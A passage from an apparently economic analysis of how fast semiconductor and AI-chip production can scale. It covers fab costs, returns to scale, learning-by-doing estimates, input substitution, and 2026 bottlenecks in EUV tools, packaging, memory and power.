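| Unnamed company, Sherman, Texas | $45 billion | 2 | $22.5 billion |
| TSMC, Brazos County, Texas | $22.6 billion | 1 | $22.6 billion |

*TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) describes the July addition, and *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) describes the Sherman proposal. The Brazos County figure comes from a tax filing covered in *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026).

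A fab now costs $22.6 billion. The cost has doubled about every four and a half years since 1970, or about every six years after inflation. Rock's law is right about the direction of costs but overstates the pace, and a small overstatement compounds to a large one over 56 years.

Fabs have also become much larger. According to lecture slides from Aalto University, the cost of a fab rose 600-fold, from $10 million in 1977 to $6 billion in 2017, and a typical fab went from processing 5,000 wafers a month in 1980 to 100,000 in 2020, while the diameter of a wafer tripled. The area of silicon processed each month therefore rose 180-fold, because there were 20 times as many wafers and each had nine times the area. The cost per unit of capacity rose only 3.3-fold over about 40 years, while American consumer prices roughly quadrupled. Chip History's *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*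 similarly finds that depreciation per wafer stayed flat for 20 years.

More recently, capacity has become more expensive. IBS estimates that a 3-nanometre fab costs about $20 billion and a 2-nanometre fab of similar capacity costs $28 billion, mainly because the newer process needs more extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Patel and Ahmad estimate that spending per unit of capacity at TSMC's Arizona site was 38 to 55 percent higher for 3-nanometre than for 5-nanometre production.

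The technology changes in these comparisons, so they measure the price of better technology. Buyers get more transistors on each wafer, and *Defying Moore* estimates that the price per transistor fell even as wafer prices rose. Whether new technology remains worth its price is a question about returns to research. Returns to scale would be decreasing if a second fab using the same process cost more than the first or produced less.

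The recent projects show no sign of this, since two fabs in Sherman would cost about twice as much as one in Brazos County. That is weak evidence because the capacities are unknown and TSMC has not made a final decision on the Brazos County fab (黃, 2026, *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*). Headline figures can also cover different spending. Patel and Ahmad point out that TSMC's original $12 billion for Arizona included all spending until 2029, while its $17 billion for a larger site in Taiwan covered only initial construction and equipment.

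### Estimates from production data

Pozdena estimated returns to scale directly from data on 386 American and Japanese production lines in June 1986. His production function was

Q = a × L^0.54 × K^0.35,

where Q is the area of silicon that a line started processing each week, L is the number of employees, K is the value of the equipment in dollars and a is a constant. The exponents sum to 0.89, so doubling both inputs would multiply output by about 1.85. The sum was not statistically different from 1, which means that the data are consistent with constant returns.

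The estimate probably understates b, because it measures output by area rather than by working chips, and equipment in dollars. A line with newer tools had more expensive equipment per square inch and could make better chips, but the regression didn't count the improvement as output. The same confusion between scale and technology makes Rock's law look like decreasing returns.

Companies' choices in 1986 also suggest that size brought little advantage. Two-thirds of the world's 1,500 or so lines started between 1,500 and 4,300 wafers a week, and companies usually expanded by adding lines instead of enlarging them. The IC Knowledge model, however, shows large savings from growth at these sizes, which equal roughly 6,500 to 19,000 wafers a month. Changes in production probably explain the difference. Pozdena counted 50 to 100 processing steps, whereas a modern process has about 5,000, according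 to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A fab with more kinds of expensive machines has to be larger to use them all well.

The estimated exponents are also out of date. TSMC expects its Brazos County fab to employ at least 2,099 people at an average salary of $133,000, or about $280 million a year. Under the depreciation periods assumed earlier, the fab and its equipment would depreciate by more than $3 billion a year. Labour is therefore very unlikely to still contribute more to output than capital does.

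Pozdena found stronger evidence of scale economies for whole companies. Using quarterly DRAM data from 1976 to 1985, he related the price of a bit of memory to output per company, controlling for time, accumulated production and market concentration. For 64-kilobit chips, the price fell as output per company rose, up to 5.4 million chips a quarter, more than four times the average. He had no cost data, so the result depends on the assumption that prices followed costs. He thought the savings came mainly from spreading design and other preparatory costs over more chips, which fits the lack of scale economies on individual lines.

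### Few companies, many fabs

Concentration in advanced chipmaking seems to suggest strongly increasing returns to scale. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produce the most advanced processors in large volumes, and TSMC is far ahead. In 2025, it earned about $62 billion from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes, which Tom's Hardware estimates was more than 17 times what Intel earned from processes that use EUV lithography.

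Economies of scale within a fab can't explain the size of TSMC's lead. TSMC shipped the equivalent of about 1.25 million wafers a month in 2025, more than ten times the output of an efficient plant. If a company needed only a large plant to compete, the market would have room for many more companies. The cost of process development is a better explanation, because each competitor has to pay it again for every new node.

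Even so, concentration is poor evidence for the size of b. Intel was once the largest maker of advanced processors and still lost its lead. ICLE attributes TSMC's success to its organisational skill and early investment in EUV lithography, while Intel struggled with its 10-nanometre process. ICLE sees each new node as another race that a smaller company can win. The Chip Insider blames heavy government subsidies for the concentration of production in a few small countries. Pozdena observed that the first companies to make a new memory chip tended to keep their market share, which could reflect either sunk design costs or production experience.

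TSMC builds fabs in sections called phases. In 2025 and 2026 it built or converted nine phases a year, up from an average of four. It plans to start 2-nanometre production in five phases within the first year, with a shared control system that makes them work as one fab. It has also announced another 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. If TSMC could cut its costs substantially by building ever-larger fabs, it would have little reason to expand by copying. So b is probably close to 1 for an industry of today's size, as long as the new fabs can get the machines and workers they need.

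## Cost declines from production experience

A fab usually makes its second million chips more cheaply than its first million, because engineers learn from each batch of wafers what goes wrong and how to fix it. Economists call this learning by doing. It differs from the savings that come from a factory's size, since engineers at a small factory can also learn if it runs for long enough. An industry that doubles its production gains experience faster, so learning could lead to increasing returns to scale.

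### How a fab raises its yield

Much of the learning in a fab consists of raising the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a badly etched hole can ruin a chip. Engineers test the wafers, trace failures back to a machine or a processing step, and correct the cause. Irwin and Klenow (1994) note in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that up to 90 percent of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that experience can cut this to below 10 percent.

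The simplest formula for yield is

Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If defects land at random, a chip receives A × D of them on average, and e^(−A × D) is the probability that it receives none.

The table applies the formula to a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, and to a small chip of 1 square centimetre. The defect densities are illustrative. The last two rows assume that a wafer holds 60 large chips and costs $15,900, as in the earlier example of a full 2-nanometre fab.

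| | 0.3 defects per cm² | 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of the small chip | 74% | 90% |
| Yield of the large chip | 9% | 45% |
| Working large chips per wafer | 5.4 | 27 |
| Wafer cost per working large chip | $2,900 | $590 |

Removing two-thirds of the defects gives five times as many working large chips from the same wafers, but only 22 percent more small ones. Learning therefore matters more for AI processors, which are large, than for most other chips. The formula underestimates how many AI processors are usable, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits, so a company can often sell a damaged chip with part of it switched off.

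Yield can't exceed 100 percent, so this kind of learning has a limit. A fab that has reached 45 percent can raise its yield by at most another factor of 2.2.

### The experience curve

Economists usually summarise learning with an experience curve, also called Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aircraft in 1936:

unit cost = c × X^(−b).

X is the total number of units produced so far and c is a constant. The exponent b measures learning here and is not the b used for factory size in the previous section. Each doubling of X multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If the learning rate is 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

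To see what this means for returns to scale, add up the cost of every unit from the first to the latest. Total spending S is the integral of unit cost:

S = c × X^(1−b) ÷ (1 − b).

Cumulative output grows as cumulative spending raised to the power 1/(1 − b). With b at 0.32, the power is about 1.47, so doubling cumulative spending multiplies cumulative output by 2^1.47, or about 2.8, compared with 2 without learning.

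How soon a producer sees this gain depends on how much experience it already has. A company that spends twice as much on a new chip over the chip's whole life makes 2.8 times as many chips. If it doubles its yearly spending on a chip it has made for a decade, it gains much less at first, because another year of production adds little to ten years of experience.

The learning curve sets no lower limit on cost, but higher yield can reduce cost only so far. Raising yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost per working chip ninefold. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a ninefold decline takes about ten doublings of cumulative output, or a 900-fold increase. Any further decline has to come from other sources, such as running more wafers through each machine.

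### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

The standard estimate for semiconductors comes from Irwin and Klenow's study of DRAM. They used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 companies and seven generations of chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Earlier studies mostly compared the average price with total output. The popular figure of 28 percent, for instance, came from annual data for 1964 to 1975 and was not adjusted for anything else that affected prices.

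Prices can fall without any learning. The first company to sell a new chip has no competitors and can charge far more than its costs. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from a model of competition in which

marginal cost = price × (1 − s/1.8).

Here s is the company's market share, and 1.8 is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. By this formula, a monopolist's cost is 44 percent of the price, while the cost for a company with a tenth of the market is 94 percent of the price. New competitors could therefore cut the price by more than half even if costs stayed the same. In the model, companies may also sell below current cost early on, because each chip they make lowers the cost of later ones.

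After these corrections, the learning rate still averaged 20 percent. In the more precise set of estimates, it ranged from 14 to 29 percent across generations. The method's weakness is that it infers any cost differences between companies from their market shares, because all companies sell at the same price.

Companies also learned from one another's production. A company learned about three times as much from making a unit itself as from a competitor making one, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. But its competitors together had usually produced more than three times as much as it had, so it learned more in total from their output than from its own.

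Spillovers between companies matter when an industry expands by adding companies. An average of 18 companies made each generation of chips. Suppose they are equally large, and each learns 0.3 times as much from a competitor's chip as from one of its own. Each company then has experience worth 1 + 0.3 × 17 = 6.1 times its own output. If all 18 double their cumulative output, their costs fall by 20 percent. If instead 18 new companies each produce as much as the old ones, each company's experience rises to 11.5 times its own output, and the old companies' costs fall by 18 percent. Without spillovers, the new companies would not lower the old ones' costs.

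Experience carried over poorly from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow tested seven cases and found an economically significant effect in only two, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. Seven companies with no experience making DRAM entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation, while five left.

If manufacturers have to learn to raise yields almost from scratch with each chip generation, that learning can't explain much of the long-run improvement in chips. Doubling production would make each generation cheaper, but the savings would not accumulate across generations.

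A later study of DRAM makers, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for each company making several products. It also found that companies learn more early in a product's life, when there are the most defects to remove according to the yield formula.

### Foundry wafers, 2004 to 2019

Most AI processors come from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) estimates learning by foundries. It uses 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported what they had paid for wafers. The responses cover roughly a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for such companies. The survey gives the foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as one producer.

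Their result depends heavily on whose experience counts. The last column applies the exponent 1/(1 − b) for the case in which every source of experience in the row doubles.

| Experience counted | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval | Output after doubling cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% | 2.1 times |
| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% | 2.4 times |
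| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% | 3.0 times |

The prices of 90-nanometre wafers show why the estimates differ so much. Taiwan and Japan began production early, at high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If countries learn only from their own production, China's slow price decline suggests slow learning. If they also learn from one another, China's low starting price reflects knowledge gained from Taiwan and Japan. Goldberg and colleagues found the same pattern for newer wafers and prefer the 22.3 percent estimate.

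That figure is close to the 20 percent for memory, but a foundry learns about seven times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit made abroad, compared with three times for DRAM. Memory chips from different companies are nearly identical, which may make one company's solutions more useful to another. Foundries also carry more experience from one technology to the next. This may be partly because the foundry model counts everything a country has produced, whereas Irwin and Klenow counted only the previous generation.

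The two studies also measure different prices. DRAM buyers pay for working chips, whose cost falls as yields improve. Foundry customers pay for wafers and bear part of the risk of defects. One contract with TSMC guaranteed a yield of only 65 percent on the first 300 wafers. Customers therefore get some of the benefit of higher yields without a change in the wafer price, so the cost of a working chip may fall faster than the foundry estimate implies.

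The estimate may include effects other than learning by doing. Goldberg and colleagues say they can't rule out that China subsidised early production, which would also explain a low starting price. They suggest that knowledge spreads partly through customers and toolmakers such as ASML, which work with foundries in several countries. If ASML sells a later entrant a better machine, the entrant's costs fall because of ASML's research as well as other foundries' experience. The model controls for changes over time that affect all technologies equally, but not for improvements specific to one technology as it matures.

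### Experience or the passage of time

Even perfect cost data would leave a harder problem. Suppose that cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative output grows at a steady rate g. Cost is then proportional to e^(−mt) and cumulative output to e^(gt). Eliminating t gives

cost ∝ X^(−m/g),

which is an experience curve with b = m/g, although nobody has learned anything from production.

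In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium and beer. They fitted several formulas to each technology's early years and used them to predict later costs. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative output, predicted best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was nearly as good. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured learning exponents closely matched m/g, the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth.

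The two laws give similar forecasts as long as production keeps growing at its usual rate, but their forecasts differ if growth speeds up. Doubling the growth rate of cumulative output doubles the rate at which costs fall under Wright's law but has no effect on it under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula based on current yearly output, which represents economies of scale. Its short-term forecasts were only slightly worse, so their data do not clearly separate the effects of experience and scale either.

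In *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002) attributed the entire fall in computer prices from 1960 to 1999 to experience and estimated b at 0.62. Prices fell by 24 percent a year while cumulative output grew by 39 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second also gives 0.62, so the regression adds little to the ratio of the two trends. When they added a time trend, it was statistically significant and the effect of experience was not. They also calculated output by dividing sales revenue by the same price index, so any error in the index affects both the price and output figures.

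Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found that six measures of storage, communication and computing had improved at an accelerating rate, in most cases since the nineteenth century. A constant time trend may therefore be the wrong alternative to test against experience, because the estimated effect of experience could wrongly include that acceleration.

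Causation also runs from price to output, because people buy more chips when chips get cheaper. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows that this generally makes estimated learning too high. Let h be the yearly fall in cost from causes other than learning, z the growth in demand that would occur at constant prices, and ε (epsilon) the responsiveness of demand to price. Cost then falls at the rate h + bg, while output grows at the rate g = z + ε × (h + bg). Solving the two equations together gives

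estimated b = (h + bz) ÷ (z + εh).

Suppose the true b is 0.1, which corresponds to a learning rate of 7 percent. If h is 10 percent, z is 20 percent and ε is 1.8, the estimated b is 0.12 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.32. That estimate implies a learning rate of 20 percent, almost three times the true rate.

Irwin and Klenow compared companies with different amounts of experience, so their estimates are less exposed to this problem. They also repeated the estimates with a time trend.

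| DRAM generation | Learning rate without a time trend | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobits | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16 kilobits | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16 kilobits, 5-volt version | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64 kilobits | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256 kilobits | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1 megabit | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4 megabits | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16 megabits | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The average falls only slightly, from 20 to 18 percent, but the estimates for the three newest generations vary widely, which is typical when a regression can't separate the effects of two similar variables. The 20 percent average is more reliable than the figure for any one generation.

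A cleaner test requires production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War, when orders depended on the fighting and did not grow exponentially. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then fell sharply, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across hundreds of products, experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the decline in costs. The version published in 2022 reaches the same conclusion.

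If the same split applied to a 20 percent learning rate for chips, b would be 0.16 and the true learning rate about 11 percent. Doubling cumulative spending would then multiply output by about 2.3 instead of 2.8. This correction is rough, because armoured cars are a poor model for chips and Lafond and colleagues found large differences between products, but it still seems more reasonable than treating the whole correlation as learning.

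### Why learning can't be added to research returns

Adding the effect of learning to the research return of about 5 would count the same fall in the cost of computing twice. The r of 5 rests on the assumption that research caused all the improvement, whereas Jovanovic and Rousseau attribute all of it to experience. *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry*, a model of microprocessor prices, assumes that production equipment improves over time without attributing the improvement to either research or experience.

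Learning from production overlaps with research. An engineer who traces a defect may be paid from the research budget, and Jovanovic and Rousseau argue that companies learn from experience which research is worth doing. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the chemical industry in which costs tracked production experience most closely for products that had their own research projects. Cumulative output may therefore be partly a proxy for research.

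To combine the two consistently, suppose the industry permanently doubles its spending on production and research, and that its output of computing eventually rises by a factor of 2^y. Spending on production contributes a factor of 2, research cuts unit cost by a factor of 2^r, and the extra experience cuts it by 2^(by). Therefore y = 1 + r + by, or

y = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − b).

With no learning, this reduces to the earlier result of 2^(1+r). With no research, it gives the experience curve's power of 1/(1 − b).

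Together, b and r must reproduce the historical fall in cost. For computers, b × 39 percent plus r × 6.8 percent should equal 24 percent, where 6.8 percent is Bloom and colleagues' growth rate for chip research. The periods and products don't match exactly, so the table is an illustration.

| Explanation of the 24 percent yearly fall | b | r | Eventual increase in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 0 | 3.5 | 23-fold |
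| Half research, half learning | 0.31 | 1.8 | 16-fold |
| All learning | 0.62 | 0 | 6-fold |
| Both counted in full | 0.62 | 3.5 | 3,700-fold |

The last row implies that prices fell by 48 percent a year, twice as fast as they actually did. The error grows so large because learning multiplies the gains from research. Among the consistent explanations, attributing more of the improvement to learning lowers the estimate. Cumulative output grew almost six times as fast as research, so each doubling of output can account for only a small part of the improvement.

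A long-run forecast that uses the full r of 5 should therefore leave learning out. The experience curve is more useful within a single chip generation, when a company has already chosen the process and new research has little time to change it.

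## Inputs that are hard to double together

A company that wants to make twice as many AI chips needs twice as many lithography machines, packaging lines, memory stacks and trained engineers at the same time. Several of these were scarce in 2026. A shortage of one input reduces output less when producers can more easily use more of the others in its place.

### When one input stays fixed

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If an input's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others, producers cut their relative use of it by σ percent. A standard production function with a constant σ is

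Y = [a × S^ρ + (1 − a) × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, S is the scarce input and X is all other inputs. The weight a is the scarce input's share of total cost at the start, when S, X and Y all equal 1.

Suppose that a is 10 percent, S stays at 1 and X rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3.

As σ approaches 1, the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = S^0.1 × X^0.9, and output rises by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 7.9. If σ is 0, producers must combine the inputs in fixed proportions, and output does not rise. For instance, an AI processor designed for eight memory stacks can't use another processor die in place of a missing stack.

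| Growth of all other inputs | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.25 | Output, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.87 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 63 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

After one doubling, output is nearly the same whether σ is 1 or 0.5. After a hundredfold expansion, output is about seven times higher with σ at 1 than with σ at 0.5, where it can never exceed ten times its starting level. An industry's modest growth is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a very large expansion.

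The price of the fixed input rises too. If each input's price equals what its last unit adds to output, increasing all the other inputs tenfold raises the fixed input's price 7.9-fold when σ is 1 and 28-fold when σ is 0.5. Its share of total cost stays at 10 percent when σ is 1 but rises to 53 percent when σ is 0.5. A scarce input that takes a growing share of the industry's spending is therefore probably hard to replace.

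In the earlier notation, doubling the physical inputs multiplies the number of chips by 2^b. If one input with a 10 percent weight can't be doubled, b falls from 1 to 0.9 when σ is 1, and to 0 when inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Even if b is 0, returns to scale are still increasing in the long run as long as r is above 1.

### EUV machines

Only ASML makes the EUV machines that print the finest layers of advanced chips. It sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Revenue from them grew by 39 percent, according to an ASML executive in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, so average revenue per machine rose by about 27 percent. Most of the standard machines sold in 2025 were a newer, faster model, so the number of machines sold understates how much the input grew.

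In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026; it sold 44 in 2025. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 percent in 2028, to about 110. It had the same growth rates in mind for its capacity of about 130 immersion machines a year, an older type that prints less demanding layers.

Three months later, ASML said that its planned supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

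So far, rising demand has increased quantity more than prices. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 36 percent more than in 2025, and a gross margin of around 56 percent, up from 52.8 percent. If its cost per unit of output stayed the same, the higher margin would imply that prices rose about 7 percent and quantity about 27 percent. This split is rough because a shift towards more profitable products also raises the margin.

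Chipmakers are also getting more output from the machines they already own. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.0 billion a year earlier. An upgrade that lets a machine process more wafers partly substitutes for a new machine, so σ is above zero even for an input with a single supplier.

ASML in turn depends on Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes its mirrors and lenses. ASML's annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on ASML's output, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). Zeiss broke ground on an expansion in Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into the first new building, which contains offices, in July 2026. The whole project adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work (Evertiq, *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen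 and key semiconductor markets*, 2026).

Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reports that Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's chip division, is confident that the company can meet demand. But a supplier has good reason to reassure its customers, and two months later ASML announced that it expected a shortfall of its own. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, so it probably needs more of other inputs besides optics.

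### Advanced wafers and packaging

*TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. The company is now expanding much faster at the most advanced nodes. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC expects to double its yearly output of 2-nanometre products in 2027 and plans three more 3-nanometre fabs. TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, but it still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would then widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders.

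TSMC's accounts suggest that prices have contributed more to its growth than to ASML's. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue in Taiwan dollars was 51 percent higher than a year earlier and its net profit was 69 percent higher, so its total costs, including tax, rose by about 36 percent. Higher prices, fuller factories and a larger share of advanced chips could each explain why revenue grew faster than costs. None of these would mean that a given set of machines was making fewer wafers.

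Packaging capacity is also short. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, mounts processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a slice of silicon that connects them. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still short in September, along with 3- and 2-nanometre wafers.

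TSMC plans to double CoWoS capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports a target of 200,000 for 2027 and a possible price rise of up to 20 percent. The planned increase in capacity is much larger, in percentage terms, than the possible increase in price.

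Wafer counts exaggerate the growth in finished packages, though. Larger chips and additional memory stacks reduce the hourly output of packaging machines and lengthen testing, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Fewer packages also fit on each wafer as they get larger. Wei said on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call that the company was mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Moving from five to nine would cut the number of packages per wafer by about 44 percent. Doubling the number of wafers would then yield only about 11 percent more packages, although each could hold far more computing.

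Intel's EMIB packaging method can replace CoWoS for some designs, and AsiaAI.FYI reports that chip designers are turning to the packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC as alternatives. Designers have to adapt a chip before they can switch, so switching is easier for their next chip than for their current one.

### HBM and ordinary memory

Memory makers can switch ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, but they then get far fewer bits from each wafer. Micron has said that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and personal computers. At that ratio, if manufacturers raised HBM's share of their wafers from 10 to 20 percent, HBM output would double, but ordinary memory output would fall by 11 percent and the total number of bits by 7 percent.

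In December 2025, Micron forecast that the industry would ship about 20 percent more bits of DRAM in 2026. Prices were already rising much faster. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 module had risen 60 percent in two months, from $149 to $239. HardverFokusz.hu reported in October 2026 that Dell expected a severe memory shortage to last until 2027.

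Demand for memory thus raised prices first and quantity later, partly because manufacturers had not bought more machines in advance. ASML's sales to memory makers fell from €8.6 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2025, and ASML expected a large increase only in 2026. Prices rose steeply because buyers of phones, laptops and servers had few ways to manage with less memory, as is the case when σ is low.

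### Engineers and electricity

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman considers skilled workers one of the biggest obstacles to rapid expansion. He says the world has plenty of people but too few with the necessary training. New employees also take time to recruit, move and bring up to speed. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with the skills to install its equipment. TSMC still reports high production costs at its overseas fabs and expects them to reduce its margin for years. Inexperienced staff are plausibly part of the reason, along with expensive construction.

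The current expansion has also raised production much more than research. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. It forecast costs of around €1.2 billion for both the first and third quarters of 2026, or €4.8 billion a year at that rate. Its research budget is barely growing, while its sales are rising by more than a third in 2026. If the rest of the industry behaves similarly, the boom can show what happens when factories expand but provides little evidence about doubling all inputs.

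Electric power limits where companies can run chips more than how many they can make. TSMC considers its customers' finances and power supplies when it plans capacity, and it sent a team to the United States to look at electricity and data-centre construction. It concluded that demand for chips still exceeded supply. TSMC has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the chips, but it would also bear much of the loss if it built fabs for customers who couldn't power their chips.

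Ten million Rubin processors would draw 25 gigawatts, assuming 2.5 kilowatts for each processor and the equipment around it. Shulman puts humanity's total energy use at about 10¹³ watts, 400 times as much. The difficulty is delivering the power to particular sites within a few years. PJM, the largest American grid operator, paid about $29 per megawatt-day for generating capacity in its auction for 2024–25 and about $270 in the next one. Power plants built in response will take years to come online.

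### Scarcity that will pass and scarcity that will last

Rising machine prices can make constant returns look like decreasing ones. If chipmakers double their spending on machines while the price of a machine rises by 20 percent, they get 1.67 times as many machines and chips. Measuring inputs by spending would then give a b of 0.74 instead of 1. The price rise transfers money from chipmakers to toolmakers. Physical returns fall only if the same quantities of machines, materials and labor produce fewer chips, as when an inexperienced workforce lowers a new fab's yield.

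A shortage is temporary if the supply of the scarce input keeps growing while its price is high. By that test, most current shortages are temporary. At 30 percent growth a year, EUV capacity doubles in 2.6 years, and TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity in about two years. DRAM supply, at its ordinary growth of 20 percent a year, doubles in 3.8 years. If producers had to use all inputs in fixed proportions, the industry could grow no faster than the slowest-growing input.

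Production of AI chips can grow faster than that for a while by taking wafers and memory from other products. But this adds much less to the industry's total output than to AI chip output, and it can't continue for long. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already accounted for 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with smartphones at 21 percent. If TSMC made nothing else, revenue from high-performance computing could rise by at most 47 percent at current prices.

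None of these inputs seems close to a permanent limit. Factories can make more mirrors and machines, and people can learn the work. Energy has an ultimate limit, but Shulman notes that the Earth receives thousands of times as much solar energy as people now use. A hundredfold expansion is more likely to be held back by a small input that nobody has yet had reason to expand. With σ at 0.5, if an input with a 10 percent weight stayed fixed while the others grew a hundredfold, output would rise to only about nine times its starting level.

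### Caution or difficulty

Shulman argues that ASML and TSMC have generally expanded far more slowly than they could have. He points out that companies making other complex products have grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years. He attributes the slower expansion to the risk of investing in new capacity, since a company that hires and trains thousands of people may have to dismiss them a few years later if the demand does not appear. Memory chip makers show how serious this danger is. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, both after prices collapsed.

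This caution can cause shortages even without any technical obstacle. Suppose that a unit of capacity costs $40 a year, whether or not it is in use, and earns $100 a year when it is. A profit-maximising company keeps adding units until the chance that customers will need the last one falls to 40 percent. It will then run short of capacity in 40 percent of years. It will stop adding units sooner if a bad year could ruin it.

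ASML's two forecasts for 2026 (ASML, 2025; ASML, 2026) show how badly a well-informed supplier can misjudge demand.

| Date of forecast | Expected sales in 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not below 2025, when sales were €32.7 billion |
| January 2026 | €34 billion to €39 billion |
| July 2026 | €43 billion to €45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44 billion to €45 billion |

In 2024, ASML told investors to expect revenue of €44 billion to €60 billion in 2030, and it now expects to reach the bottom of that range four years early. At the start of 2026, it still said it had "plenty of time" to deal with demand for 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Its capital spending fell from €2.07 billion to €1.57 billion in 2025, while it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. ASML clearly had the money to expand sooner, but more buildings of its own would have achieved little without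 more optics from Zeiss.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, were much more sceptical about rapid growth. Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had earlier advised chip companies on their supply chains. They gave a 46 percent chance that the world would massively expand its production of chips and power by 2043, assuming the necessary AI software and robots already existed. They thought expansion would be easy if AI needed about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Like Shulman, they cited the size of the investment and its uncertain return. Technical difficulty matters more in their forecast of chip efficiency, which they expected to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years.

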